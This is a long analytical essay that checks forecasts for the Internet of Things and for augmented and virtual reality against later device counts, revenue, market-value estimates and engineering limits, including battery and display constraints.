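In 2010 and 2011, the network equipment makers Ericsson and Cisco forecast that the world would have 50 billion connected devices by 2020. The actual number that year was about 22 billion including phones and computers, or about 12 billion without them. Companies and households have kept connecting devices, and a few uses, such as electricity meters that send in their own readings, are now common. But by most definitions the world won't reach 50 billion until the 2030s, and the economic gains have also fallen short of early estimates.

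### Where the 50 billion came from

An Ericsson manager told IoT Global Network (2013) that the figure came from a 2009 strategy review. Hans Vestberg, Ericsson's chief executive, gave it at a press conference in February 2010, according to Converge Digest's *Ericsson's Vestberg* (2010), and repeated it to shareholders in April. Ericsson's *CEO to shareholders* (2010) calls it a "vision", a weaker word than "forecast", but it included a number and a date, and people used it as a forecast.

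Ericsson's white paper *More than 50 billion connected devices* lists some of the trends behind its forecast but doesn't add them up. It forecast 3 billion subscribers with money to spend on connected services, 1.5 billion vehicles and 3 billion utility meters by 2020. Subscribers in mature markets would typically have five to ten devices each. If all 3 billion subscribers had that many, they would own 15 to 30 billion devices, and the vehicles and meters would bring the total to between 19.5 and 34.5 billion. To reach 50 billion, at least 15 billion more devices would have to come from factories, shops, farms and public services, for which the white paper gives no estimate. It mentions 100 billion processors, but that is the number shipped over many years, not the number of devices in use.

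Cisco's version appears in *The Internet of Things*, a white paper by the company's chief futurist, Dave Evans (2011). The paper starts with the 500 million devices connected in 2003 and assumes that the number doubles every 5.32 years. The doubling time came from a study in which Chinese researchers used internet routing data from 2001 to 2006 to measure the size of the network, not the number of devices.

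This method doesn't produce 50 billion. There are 17 years between 2003 and 2020, so it gives

0.5 billion × 2^(17 / 5.32) = 4.6 billion

The white paper also says that there were 12.5 billion connected devices in 2010, because so many people had bought smartphones and tablets. That is ten times what the method gives for that year. Cisco probably got its forecasts by doubling 12.5 billion every five years, since this gives exactly the 25 billion for 2015 and 50 billion for 2020 that Evans published.

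If so, Cisco assumed growth of only about 15 percent a year, which was not extravagant. The starting figure looks more doubtful, because a later Cisco paper, from about 2013, put the number of connected things at about 10 billion, fewer than Evans had counted for 2010. Starting from 10 billion in 2013, the same growth rate would have given about 26 billion in 2020.

### A trillion, and then fewer

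IBM's forecast was even higher, at a trillion connected devices by 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Popular Internet of Things Forecast of 50 Billion Devices by 2020* (2016). Gartner counted 4.9 billion in 2015, excluding phones and computers, which is about 0.5 percent of IBM's figure (a size error of 0.005). The research firm IHS included phones and computers and counted 17.6 billion in 2016, still less than 2 percent of IBM's figure.

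By 2016 most forecasters had cut their numbers. Evans, who had left Cisco, now expected 30 billion devices in 2020, and Ericsson expected 28 billion in 2021. IHS forecast 30.7 billion for 2020 and the research firm IDC forecast 28.1 billion. Gartner's 2013 forecast for 2020 was already lower than Ericsson's and Cisco's, at 26 billion, according to the blog docscada (2016). In November 2015 Gartner cut it to 20.8 billion, The Register reported. Journalists and companies kept citing the 50 billion figure, which surprised even Evans.

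Ericsson's cut was larger than its headline figures suggest. Hunn, in *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion*, explains that the original 50 billion included around 20 billion IoT devices with their own mobile connection. In slides from November 2015, Ericsson (2015) expected 1.5 billion of these by 2021. That was a cut of more than 90 percent to the part of the forecast that mattered most to Ericsson's customers, the mobile operators. The new figure was slightly too low, since there were already 1.7 billion such devices by the end of 2020.

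Many of the forecasters stood to gain from high forecasts. Janna Anderson of Elon University helped survey more than 1,600 experts about the Internet of Things in 2013. She told IEEE Spectrum that people who market the technology, or whose income depends on enthusiasm for it, were more likely to make enthusiastic predictions.

### Scoring the forecasts for 2020

Even the "actual" figures for the world's connected devices are estimates, because nobody can count the devices directly. According to IEEE Spectrum, research firms usually add up several years of sales, subtract the devices that owners have probably replaced or thrown away, and estimate how many of the rest are online. An IHS analyst thought that 90 percent of communications devices were switched on, but that perhaps only half of cars and accessories ever got connected.

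*State of the IoT 2020* (2020), by the German research firm IoT Analytics, is the most useful source for scoring the forecasts because it gives the 2020 total under both definitions. The firm counted 11.7 billion IoT devices and another 10 billion phones, laptops and computers. Ericsson (2020) gave a similar figure for IoT devices alone, 12.6 billion.

| Forecast for 2020 | Did the forecast include phones and computers? | Size error without them (11.7 billion) | Size error with them (21.7 billion) |
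|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson and Cisco: 50 billion | Yes | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| IHS, 2016: 30.7 billion | Yes | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| IDC, 2016: 28.1 billion | No | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Gartner, 2013: 26 billion | No | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Gartner, 2015: 20.8 billion | No | 0.56 | 1.04 |

The forecast of 50 billion devices should be scored at 0.43, the ratio of actual to forecast devices, because Vestberg and Evans both included phones and computers. Critics who compare it with 11.7 billion, a count that excludes phones and computers, nearly halve that score. Gartner's 2015 forecast excluded them, so comparing it with a count that includes them would make it look almost perfect. The devices it covered reached only a little over half the number predicted. Gartner expected their number to grow by about 34 percent a year from 2015 to 2020, but by IoT Analytics' count it grew by about 19 percent a year.

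Other firms' counts would change the scores even more. ABI Research put the number of IoT devices in 2020 at 6.6 billion, while Juniper Research put it at 35 billion, according to Vumetric's *Total number of IoT connections to reach 83 billion by 2024* (2020). The size error for the 50 billion forecast would be 0.13 using ABI's count and 0.70 using Juniper's.

Comparing a firm's forecast with its own later count doesn't always work either. ABI Research's *The Internet of Things Will Drive Wireless Connected Devices to 40.9 Billion* (2014) says that there were more than 16 billion wireless devices in 2014 and that 44 percent of them were phones, computers and other hubs. That leaves about 9 billion other devices, but ABI's later count for 2020 was about a quarter lower. The number can't have fallen that much during a boom, so ABI must have changed its definition or its method, and the later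 count can't be used to score the forecast.

### How late is the 50 billion?

Five years after the deadline, the total is still far below 50 billion, excluding phones and computers. IoT Analytics counted 21.1 billion IoT devices at the end of 2025, and Ericsson's *IoT connections outlook* gives 22.3 billion. GSMA Intelligence is the research arm of the mobile industry's trade association. Its *IoT market forecast to 2030* (2024) predicts 38.7 billion in 2030 after growth of 8 percent a year, which implies about 26 billion in 2025.

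The timing error depends on forecasts for the next few years. According to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025), IoT Analytics expects 39 billion devices in 2030 and more than 50 billion by 2035. Ericsson expects 47.1 billion in 2031, which would mean reaching 50 billion in 2032. The table holds the number of phones and computers at 10 billion because IoT Analytics describes that market as almost saturated.

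| What counts as a device | Latest total | Year the total reaches 50 billion | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoT devices only | 21 to 22 billion (2025) | 2032 to 2035 | 12 to 15 years late |
| IoT devices, phones and computers | About 31 billion (2025) | 2030 or 2031 | 10 or 11 years late |
| The same, plus wired sensors behind gateways | About 50 billion (2023) | About 2023 | About 3 years late |

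Including phones and computers nearly doubles the total for 2020 but brings the date forward by only a few years, because IoT devices account for almost all the growth.

In the last row, IoT Analytics (2024) counts a gateway, a box that collects readings from several sensors and passes them on, as one device however many sensors are wired to it. For 2023 this rule gave 16.6 billion devices and left out 23.4 billion wired sensors and other end points, including smoke detectors, security cameras and factory instruments. Including them would make the forecast of 50 billion look only three years late, but it would also raise the starting figure, because factories had wired sensors long before 2010. Ericsson and Cisco would then have had to forecast a much higher number.

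Some later forecasts were much more accurate. In 2018 IoT Analytics predicted 21.5 billion devices for 2025, a size error of 0.98 over seven years. Two years later it raised the forecast to 30.9 billion, a size error of 0.68, citing a boom in China, fitness wearables and smart speakers. Its 2025 article mentions the 2018 forecast but not the 2020 one. GSMA Intelligence's *IoT Connections Forecast* (2020) predicted 24.0 billion for 2025, about 9 percent below the total implied by GSMA Intelligence's later figures.

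Ericsson's 2020 forecast shows that a total can be about right while an important part of it is wrong. Ericsson predicted 26.9 billion IoT connections in 2026, and at the current growth rate there will be about 25 billion. But it also expected about 2.7 billion of them to use NB-IoT and Cat-M, two kinds of mobile network designed for cheap, low-power devices. Those connections had reached only one billion by the end of 2025, according to *Why the Internet of Things still matters for businesses* (Nordqvist, 2026). The forecast would have badly misled a company that made chips for those networks.

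### What the devices are worth

Forecasts in dollars were even more impressive, and harder to check. Cisco estimated in about 2013 that connecting people, processes, data and things would create $14.4 trillion of "Value at Stake" over the ten years to 2022. This is the decade's total potential profit from higher revenue or lower costs, including profit that one company takes from another. docscada repeats the figure as a prediction that the IoT "ecosystem" will be worth $14.4 trillion by 2022, which makes it sound like the size of a market.

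McKinsey's estimates are more careful. In 2015 it put the economic value of the IoT at $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion a year by 2025. In 2021 it estimated that companies and consumers had captured $1.6 trillion of value in 2020, towards the low end of what it had expected. It lowered its range for 2025 to $2.8 trillion to $6.3 trillion, cutting the top by more than two-fifths. For 2030 it forecast $5.5 trillion to $12.6 trillion, roughly the range it had originally given for 2025.

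These estimates are of economic value, not sales, so they include the money a factory saves when a sensor warns that a pump is about to fail, and the time a commuter saves when connected traffic lights shorten a journey. These benefits are real, but to measure them a researcher has to know what would have happened without the device. The factory's mechanics, for example, might have heard the pump rattling anyway. Researchers also have to put a price on things nobody buys, such as an hour of a commuter's time, and decide how much of the factory's saving to attribute to the sensor when the factory hired a better maintenance manager in the same year.

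Estimates can also go wrong by treating transfers as gains. Evans cites a power company in Delhi that was once not paid for more than half of the electricity it distributed, and suggests that connected sensors could help such companies identify theft. If smart meters stop $1 million of theft, the company is $1 million better off, but the people who used to take the power are worse off by about as much. An estimate of company profits would include the whole million, but an estimate of the benefit to society should include only the net gain, for example from less waste.

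Revenue is easier to check, and it has also fallen short of forecasts. docscada cites an IDC forecast of $1.7 trillion a year by 2020. GSMA Intelligence's *IoT revenue* (2020) implies that the market was worth little more than $300 billion in 2019, though the two firms may not count the same products. GSMA Intelligence forecast $900 billion for 2025, after cutting its forecast by $200 billion because of the pandemic. The most comparable recent figure comes from IoT Analytics' *State of enterprise IoT* (2026), which puts the market for businesses alone at $324 billion in 2025.

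Mobile operators gained many IoT connections but little revenue from them. Advanced Television's *Cellular IoT connectivity revenues at €14.5bn in 2025* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm Berg Insight that IoT devices made up about 32 percent of all mobile subscriptions at the end of 2025. Each device brought in an average of €0.31 a month, and IoT accounted for only 1 to 4 percent of the largest operators' service revenue. Connections grew by 11 percent that year, but revenue grew by only 5 percent because the average price fell.

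### Why connecting things was harder than it looked

In a 2011 white paper, Evans named three main barriers: a shortage of internet addresses, the difficulty of powering sensors, and a lack of common standards. Evans concluded that "these issues will get worked out." That was broadly true of addresses. Many devices can share one address behind a router or gateway, so the shortage didn't stop anyone from installing sensors. The other two barriers lasted much longer.

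**Standards.** A building's door locks might use Bluetooth, its lights Zigbee (a short-range radio system for small devices) and its cameras Wi-Fi. Even if two devices use the same radio, their makers may describe a temperature or a fault differently. Someone then has to write and maintain software to translate between them. McKinsey estimated in 2015 that about 40 percent of the potential value of the Internet of Things depended on different systems working together.

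Devices can also outlast the wireless standards they use. A water meter may stay in the ground for 15 years. By the end of 2025, according to Ericsson, 80 mobile operators had shut down their 3G networks and 46 had shut down 2G. AT&T closed its NB-IoT service in the United States in November 2024, although the network was designed for devices with long battery lives. A utility whose network closes may have to send someone to every meter.

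A wireless sensor uses most of its power when it transmits, so its battery life depends on how often it reports. A hypothetical sensor might have a 2,400 milliamp-hour battery and draw 0.01 milliamps when idle and 100 milliamps for two seconds each time it sends a reading.

| Sends a reading | Power used per day | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 80 milliamp-hours | 1 month |
| Every hour | 1.6 milliamp-hours | About 4 years |
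| Once a day | 0.3 milliamp-hours | More than 20 years on paper, less in practice because batteries lose charge with age |

A company with 10,000 sensors that report every hour would have to replace about 2,400 batteries a year. At €40 a visit, that would cost nearly €100,000, compared with about €37,000 for mobile connections at Berg Insight's average price. Ericsson said in its white paper that the cost of connectivity was no longer a significant factor. That may have been true of network charges, but sensor owners still have to pay someone to change the batteries.

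Each connected device is a computer that someone might break into, and a cheap one may never get a software update. In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers by trying factory-set passwords. Attackers then used the devices to flood Dyn, a company that directs internet traffic, and many people in the United States temporarily lost access to Twitter, Netflix and other sites. Governments were slow to respond. According to IoT Analytics, the first country to make security standards for such devices compulsory was Britain, in 2024.

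Most factories contain machines of different ages from different manufacturers, which makes them hard to connect. Some have no sensors, and others produce data in a format that only the manufacturer's software can read. A company may have to stop the production line to install sensors and a gateway, then find someone who can tell a worrying vibration from a harmless one. Even then, much of the data may go unused. McKinsey described an oil rig with 30,000 sensors whose operators examined only about 1 percent of the data.

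These costs help explain why so many projects stop after a trial. An engineer can watch 20 sensors on a new machine and fix any that fail. With 20,000 sensors at 50 sites, the company needs staff, spare parts, security updates and the agreement of 50 site managers. It may also find that the savings came from a single machine that was already about to break.

Cisco surveyed 1,845 business and IT managers in the United States, Britain and India in 2017. They said 60 percent of IoT projects stalled at the trial stage, and only 26 percent of companies had run a project they considered a complete success. Microsoft surveyed about 3,000 decision-makers in 2019 and found that 30 percent of projects failed at the trial stage. The figures may differ partly because Cisco counted stalled projects, which can still restart, while Microsoft counted failed ones. Both companies sell help with such projects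 and relied on managers' opinions of their own work, so the surveys are better evidence that failure was common than of its exact rate.

### Predix and IoT Core

Large technology suppliers struggled too. General Electric (GE) built Predix, a software platform for collecting and analysing data from industrial machines such as turbines and jet engines, and said in 2015 that it would be one of the world's ten largest software companies by 2020. GE had the advantage of making many of the machines itself. But a model that predicts faults in a gas turbine is of little use for a locomotive or another company's pump, so GE had to redo much of the work for each kind of equipment. It also planned to run its own data centres, then gave up and used Amazon's and Microsoft's. In 2017 it paused some development to fix technical problems. At the end of 2018 it announced it would move its industrial software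 into a separate company with annual revenue of about $1.2 billion. It had been aiming for about $15 billion from all its digital business by 2020.

Google's IoT Core was a narrower service that checked the identity of customers' devices and passed their data to Google's cloud, where other programs could analyse it. In 2022 Google gave customers a year's notice that it would close the service, saying its partners could serve them better, and it closed the service in August 2023. Customers had to redirect all their devices to another service, which is easy if the devices accept remote updates but very expensive if they don't.

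Both cases show that a supplier can fail in a growing market. The number of connected devices in use grew throughout, so neither failure is evidence that demand had collapsed. A buyer who installs equipment for 15 years should therefore ask what happens if the supplier's software lasts only five.

### Where connected devices became ordinary

Smart electricity meters are probably the clearest success. The US Energy Information Administration counted about 119 million in 2022, or 72 percent of the country's electricity meters. A meter doesn't move and has a power supply, so it avoids the battery problem, and it saves money by replacing regular visits from a meter reader. Utilities can also install meters everywhere without persuading each household to buy one, and governments often require them to. Ericsson's white paper had cited a European rule that 80 percent of meters should be smart by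 2020.

Vehicles are another large group. Delivery companies track their vans, and carmakers build mobile connections into new cars. Regulation helped here too, but later than Ericsson expected. In its white paper, Ericsson said that by 2014 all new cars in the European Union would need eCall, which automatically phones the emergency services after a crash. The requirement took effect in 2018, at first only for new models.

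In industry, IoT Business News' *State of enterprise IoT in 2025* (2025) names carmakers and process manufacturers, such as chemical plants, among the leading users. An unexpected stoppage costs a chemical plant a lot of money, so an early warning is worth paying for. At home, people have bought smart speakers, televisions, doorbells and thermostats in large numbers, mostly for convenience. Transforma Insights (2026) expects inventory management, mainly electronic price labels on shop shelves, to be one of the two biggest groups of IoT devices by 2035.

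### Gartner's placements

Gartner's analysts placed the Internet of Things midway up the climb to the peak in about 2013 and at the peak in 2014, when they estimated that it would reach the plateau in five to ten years, between 2019 and 2024. It was still at the peak in 2015. After that they replaced it on the emerging technologies chart with a narrower entry, "IoT platform", meaning the kind of software that GE and Google were selling. The chart therefore never showed the Internet of Things as a whole in the trough or on the plateau.

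The estimate can't be scored for the Internet of Things in general, because nobody can say what 30 percent of its target audience would be. For American electricity meters, it was, if anything, too cautious. A factory manager would have learned little from it about when predictive maintenance would be routine.

### Late, and under other names

The Internet of Things arguably did arrive. The Economist's *IoT Business Index 2020*, a report sponsored by the chip designer Arm, argued that its long-predicted advent was "at last coming to pass". It cited a count of 9.5 billion devices at the end of 2019, against the 8.5 billion that IoT Analytics had predicted. People also rarely use the term for things they own. They talk about a smart doorbell or a connected car, and an engineer may talk about condition monitoring, so a news search for "Internet of Things" would miss most of this.

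Gartner also has a new name, "machine customers", for connected devices that can buy things for their owners, such as a printer that orders its own ink. Arnott, Scheibenreif and Middleton (2025), in *Forecast Analysis*, predict that consumers will have 1.8 billion of them in 2026 and 4.2 billion in 2030.

The change of name explains why the technology seems to have vanished, but it doesn't make the original claims true. Vestberg told the industry in 2010 that it could "transform other industries such as health, transport, media, government and utilities". Utilities are the best example, because smart meters have replaced the old way of reading meters in many places. Fleet managers also work differently now that they can see where every van is. Health care has changed much less. Ericsson suggested in its white paper that smart devices could make up for a worldwide shortage of 2.4 million health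 workers, but the World Health Organization still projects a shortage of about 11 million by 2030. For most households, a speaker that turns off the lights is convenient but not transformative.

Growth no longer looks like the start of a sudden change either. Business spending on the Internet of Things rose by 10 percent in 2024, the slowest rate since IoT Analytics began tracking it, and by 13 percent in 2025. These rates are healthy for an established industry. Evans claimed in 2011 that the Internet of Things "will change everything—including ourselves", but the rates fit much better with a technology that spreads one use at a time, as each use becomes cheap and reliable enough to pay for itself.

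## Augmented and virtual reality: what was forecast and what happened

Forecasts for augmented and virtual reality (AR and VR) were much further off than those for 3D printing or the Internet of Things. Two well-known forecasts put the combined market at $150 billion or more in 2020, but it came to about $12 billion. Goldman Sachs expected companies to ship more than 20 times as many headsets in 2025 as they did. Millions of people are now buying smart glasses with a camera, speakers and an AI assistant, but most have no display.

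### Gartner's placements

AR spent more than a decade on Gartner's emerging technologies chart, including at least four years in the trough.

| Chart | AR | VR |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | On the chart | |
| About 2011 | Near the peak | |
| 2015 | Entering the deepest part of the trough, 5 to 10 years from the plateau | |
| 2017 | In the trough | On the slope of enlightenment |
| 2018 | Almost at the bottom of the trough, still 5 to 10 years away | Removed |
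| 2019 | Removed | |

AREA's *Augmented Reality on Gartner's 2015 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies* (2015) is the source for the 2015 placement, which implied that AR would reach the plateau between 2020 and 2025. In 2018 the estimate was still five to ten years, which moved the implied dates to between 2023 and 2028. ARPost's *Augmented Reality Disappeared From Gartner's Hype Cycle* (2020) dates AR's fall into the trough to 2018, but AR was already there by 2015.

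The VR developer who writes the blog Skarredghost asked Gartner why it had removed VR, and later AR, from its hype cycle. In *Virtual Reality is reaching a mature state according to Gartner* (2018), a spokesperson replies that VR was "rapidly approaching a much more mature stage". *Augmented reality is reaching a mature state according to Gartner* (2019) reports that Gartner gave an almost identical reason for removing AR.

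The reason is plausible for VR, which was already on the slope, but hard to believe for AR. Gartner (2018) had written a year earlier that AR had "almost reached the bottom" of the trough, so AR would have had to skip most of the recovery. The spokesperson also said that Gartner drops some technologies after three years to make room for new ones. Gartner didn't say that it dropped AR for this reason, but this explanation fits the placements better.

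Some businesses were using AR for maintenance and VR for training by then, so Gartner's answer was defensible for business use. The blog's author agreed about VR in business but thought that consumer VR had only just left the trough and that consumer AR was probably entering it. Counting removal from the chart as success would give two successes in 2018 and 2019, when few households owned either kind of device.

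### The forecasts for 2020

Digi-Capital, an advisory firm run by Merel, forecast that augmented reality (AR) and virtual reality (VR) would generate $150 billion in revenue by 2020 (Merel, 2015, *Augmented and virtual reality to hit $150 billion, disrupting mobile by 2020*). AR was to account for $120 billion and VR for $30 billion (Gaudiosi, 2015, *How augmented reality and virtual reality will generate $150 billion in revenue*). Nine months later Digi-Capital cut the AR figure to $90 billion because consumer AR was running a year late, but left the VR figure unchanged (Advanced Television, 2016, *VR revenue could be $120bn by 2020*).

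IDC was even more optimistic. In *Worldwide Revenues for Augmented and Virtual Reality Forecast to Reach $162 Billion* (2016), it predicted that revenues would grow from $5.2 billion in 2016 to more than $162 billion in 2020.

In November 2020 IDC estimated that year's spending on AR and VR at about $12 billion, less than half of what Digi-Capital had forecast for VR alone. IDC's 2016 forecast implied growth of 136 percent a year, but the market grew by about 23 percent a year. A forecast of no growth would have been closer, since it would have been too low by a factor of 2.3, while IDC's was too high by a factor of 13.5.

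The pandemic explains little of this. In November 2019, before it began, IDC had already cut its forecast for 2020 to $18.8 billion.

Shipment forecasts did no better. ABI Research (2015) expected companies to ship 21 million pairs of AR glasses in 2020. ABI's *Virtual Reality Devices to Ship 43 Million Units by 2020* predicted that 25 million of those devices would be "mobile", mostly cheap holders that turn a phone into a headset. Google and Samsung gave up on phone holders around 2019. In 2025, companies shipped only about 15 million AR and VR devices of all kinds.

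### Three scenarios for 2025

Goldman Sachs published three scenarios in January 2016, which is more informative than a single number because it shows how uncertain the analysts were.

| Scenario for 2025 | Hardware | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated uptake | $110 billion | $72 billion | $182 billion |
| Base case | $45 billion | $35 billion | $80 billion |
| Delayed uptake | $15 billion | $8 billion | $23 billion |

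In its base case, Goldman assumed that companies would ship 125 million headsets a year by 2025. It described this as far slower than the adoption of smartphones or tablets. It expected 216 million people to play VR and AR games, 95 million to watch live events, and 3.2 million engineers to use the devices at work.

Scoring the shipments requires separating devices that display images from those that don't. IDC (2025) expected shipments of 14.3 million in 2025, including glasses without displays. Ubrani and Llamas (2026), two IDC analysts, later reported slightly faster growth than IDC had forecast, which implies shipments of about 14.8 million. Judging by IDC's figures for glasses without displays, they made up roughly 9 million of these. That leaves 5 or 6 million headsets and display glasses, a size error of less than 0.05.

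Goldman's dollar forecast was also wrong, even though its highest total was nearly eight times its lowest. Hardware revenue would have reached the $15 billion in the delayed scenario only if the 14.8 million devices had sold for an average of about $1,000. Meta made about 72 percent of them, and most of its devices cost $300 to $500. Software revenue is harder to check because no available count matches Goldman's categories.

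### An hour a day in the metaverse

In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta, after the "metaverse", a shared virtual world where people would work, shop and meet. Four months later Gartner (2022) predicted that 25 percent of people (about 2.1 billion) would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026.

How close the forecast came depends on what counts as the metaverse. Campus Technology's *By 2026, 1 in 4 People Will Spend at Least 1 Hour* (2022) quotes Gartner's definition, which says the metaverse is "accessible through any type of device", so users don't need a headset. If they did, five years of shipments at the 2025 rate would provide 74 million devices, enough for less than 1 percent of the world's people. Without that requirement, the best candidate is probably Roblox, a platform where people play in worlds that other users have built. It had about 150 million daily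 users in late 2025, less than 2 percent of the world's population.

The forecast failed. It is hard to count video calls, online shopping and social media towards it, because the forecast might then have been true on the day Gartner published it. Gartner's press release also said that people were doing these things in separate environments and would eventually do them in a single one, which does not exist.

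| Forecast | Outcome | Size error |
|---|---|---|
| Digi-Capital, 2015: $150 billion in 2020 | About $12 billion | 0.08 |
| Digi-Capital, 2016: $120 billion in 2020 | About $12 billion | 0.10 |
| IDC, 2016: $162 billion in 2020 | About $12 billion | 0.07 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2016: 125 million headsets in 2025 | 5 or 6 million with displays | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| The same, counting glasses without displays | About 14.8 million | 0.12 |
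| Gartner, 2022: 25 percent of people in the metaverse by 2026 | Under 2 percent on Roblox | Below 0.1 |

### Why AR glasses are hard to make

AR glasses have to be light enough to wear all day, and almost every improvement to the picture makes them heavier, hotter or quicker to run out of power.

The field of view is the angle that the image covers. At a distance d, an angle θ gives a window of this width:

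width = 2d × tan(θ / 2)

Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses, which went on sale in 2025, have a 20-degree field of view. At two metres, that makes a window about 70 centimetres wide, enough for a text message but small enough to cut off most of a life-size person. A 50-degree field of view would widen the window to almost 1.9 metres. But an image that covers 2.5 times the angle in each direction needs about six times as many pixels and six times as much light to stay as sharp and bright.

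Daylight makes the brightness problem worse. Transparent lenses can only add light to what the wearer sees, so a bright background washes out the image. The table shows the contrast for hypothetical glasses that deliver 500 nits (a unit of brightness) to the eye.

| Background | Brightness of background | Contrast, / background |
|---|---|---|
| Living room | 100 nits | 6 |
| Overcast street | 2,000 nits | 1.25 |
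| Sunlit pavement | 10,000 nits | 1.05 |

A contrast of 2 on the sunlit pavement would take 10,000 nits, twenty times as much light. Darker lenses would help outdoors but make it hard to see indoors. Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest headsets avoid the problem by covering the eyes and showing a video of the room on opaque screens. The picture is much better, but the wearer has to wear a computer and two screens on their face.

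The light and processing take power. A lithium battery stores about a quarter of a watt-hour per gram, so glasses that draw 2 watts for eight hours would need a 64-gram battery. A pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses weighs only about 50 grams. The 2 watts also turn into heat next to the wearer's temples. Manufacturers can move the battery or processor into a pocket, as Apple did with the Vision Pro's battery, but the wearer then has a cable and another object to carry. Meta plans to do something similar with the $1,300 VR glasses it will launch in spring 2027, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026).

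Even a bright, lightweight display can be uncomfortable. When someone looks at a virtual object half a metre away, their eyes turn inwards as they would for a real one, but still have to focus at the fixed distance set by the optics, often about two metres. In dioptres, the unit opticians use, the mismatch is 1/0.5 − 1/2 = 1.5, which many people find tiring. Lenses that change focus can reduce the strain, but they add weight and require eye tracking. VR can also cause motion sickness if the picture lags behind the wearer's head. Drawing the picture faster takes more processing, which also adds to the heat and shortens battery life.

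Even if engineers solved all of these problems, people would still need a reason to wear the device every day. Most of them already carry a phone with a sharper screen and far more apps. Developers don't want to write apps for a device with few users, and the lack of apps discourages people from buying it.

### From Google Glass to the Vision Pro

Google Glass was a light device that did very little. It had a camera and a tiny display above one eye, and early customers got it in 2013 for $1,500. Many people disliked the idea that a wearer might be filming them, and Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in January 2015. It kept selling a workplace version until 2023.

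Magic Leap tried to make virtual three-dimensional objects look as if they were really in the room. It had raised more than $2 billion by the time it launched a $2,295 headset in 2018. Press reports said it sold about 6,000 headsets in the first six months, against a first-year target of 100,000. It then turned to business customers.

Microsoft aimed at businesses from the start and had better results at first. Its HoloLens 2 cost $3,500 and weighed 566 grams, a tolerable weight for a mechanic doing a one-hour repair. In 2021 the US Army agreed to buy up to 120,000 headsets based on it, in a contract worth as much as $21.9 billion over ten years. Soldiers who tested the headset in 2022 reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Of those who felt discomfort, more than 80 percent felt it in under three hours. Microsoft stopped making HoloLens in 2024, and the defence company Anduril took over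 the Army programme in 2025.

Apple's Vision Pro (2024) has the best display of the group. It costs $3,499, weighs more than 600 grams without its battery and runs for about two hours on a charge. IDC estimated that Apple shipped about 390,000 headsets in 2024.

AR has spread much further on phones. Pokémon Go, a game in which players find virtual creatures in real places, became a worldwide craze in 2016, and the game's owner sold its games business for $3.5 billion in 2025. But many players turned off the camera view, which is the AR part of the game, because it drained the battery and made the creatures harder to catch. Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, says that more than 300 million people a day use its AR features, such as filters that put dog ears on a face. Phone AR is a clear success by number of users, and it required no new hardware, but it hasn't changed how most people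 work or shop.

Meta has spent the most. Its AR and VR division, Reality Labs, lost $83.6 billion from 2020 to 2025 on revenue of $11.8 billion, according to Outlook Respawn. *Reality Labs Lost $4.62 Billion in Q2* (Whitfield, 2026) puts the total loss from late 2020 to mid-2026 at about $88 billion. Output Lag reports another $4.13 billion loss in the third quarter, which brings the total to about $92 billion. These losses include long-term research, and about 70 percent of the division's spending now goes to AI glasses and other wearables, so they aren't simply the cost of failed VR headsets. They do show that a lack of money didn't hold the technology back.

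### The glasses people are buying

Meta's successful product is the Ray-Ban Meta range, which it makes with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica. Most models look like ordinary glasses and have a camera, small speakers and an AI assistant that can answer questions about what the wearer is looking at. Omdia's *Global AI glasses shipments reach 8.7 million units* (2026) reports that shipments of AI glasses more than quadrupled in 2025, to 8.7 million, and that 7.4 million of these were Meta's.

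Growth continued in early 2026. Computer Weekly's *XR market rewriting its own rules as smart glasses use surges* (2026) gives IDC's estimate of 2.25 million display-less glasses in the first quarter, compared with 2.7 million in all of 2024. Counterpoint Research's *Global Smart Glasses Ecosystem & Market Trends H1 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the smart-glasses market grew 212 percent in the first half of the year and that Meta had about 84 percent of it. IDC puts Meta's first-quarter share at 69.2 percent, but Virtual Reality News explains that the two firms define the market differently.

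Sales growth then seems to have slowed. EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) reports that wearables revenue, which includes its Nuance Audio hearing devices, grew by 20 percent in the third quarter. KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* confirms that sales of the Meta glasses grew more slowly than earlier in the year. Some customers may have been waiting for the third-generation Ray-Ban Meta, which EssilorLuxottica (2026) announced in late September. One weak quarter isn't enough to show whether the slowdown is temporary or demand has reached its limit.

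Meta also faces more competition. In early 2026, Xiaomi and RayNeo, which sell glasses mainly in China, each had 3 or 4 percent of the market that IDC tracks. Skarredghost reports that Samsung and Google launched their glasses in November and that Apple aims to announce a pair in 2027. Privacy is a problem, as it was for Google Glass. EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026) says that the European Data Protection Board has recommended clearer signs that glasses are recording.

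Glasses that can't show images are not AR, and counting them nearly triples the 2025 total. Glasses with displays are closer to AR, though many, such as those from XREAL and Viture, mostly serve as portable screens for a phone or computer.

It is less clear whether people buy smart glasses for the AI. Counterpoint Research's *Global Smart Glasses Shipments Grew 139 Percent YoY in H2 2025* (2026) calls AI glasses the main driver of growth and says they made up 88 percent of shipments. But that share could just mean that manufacturers now put an assistant in nearly every model. IDC's *XR Market Expands 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Take Center Stage* (2026) attributes demand to hands-free audio and cameras as well as AI.

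The nearest thing to a test of AI's effect on sales is a comparison of two generations of the same product. Meta and EssilorLuxottica launched Ray-Ban Stories in 2021 without an AI assistant comparable to the next version's. They sold about 300,000 pairs in the first year and a half, and fewer than a tenth of owners were still using them every month. The companies sold about 2 million pairs of the next version in a similar period. It also had a better camera and better sound, so AI can't account for the whole increase. Figures on how often owners use the assistant would help show how much it contributed.

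### Wrong or early?

Every forecast in the table failed by its own deadline, so the numbers were wrong even if the demand comes later. A supplier that built a factory for 125 million headsets would have gone bankrupt long before the demand arrived. Whether the forecasters were right about the direction depends on whether they were forecasting VR or AR.

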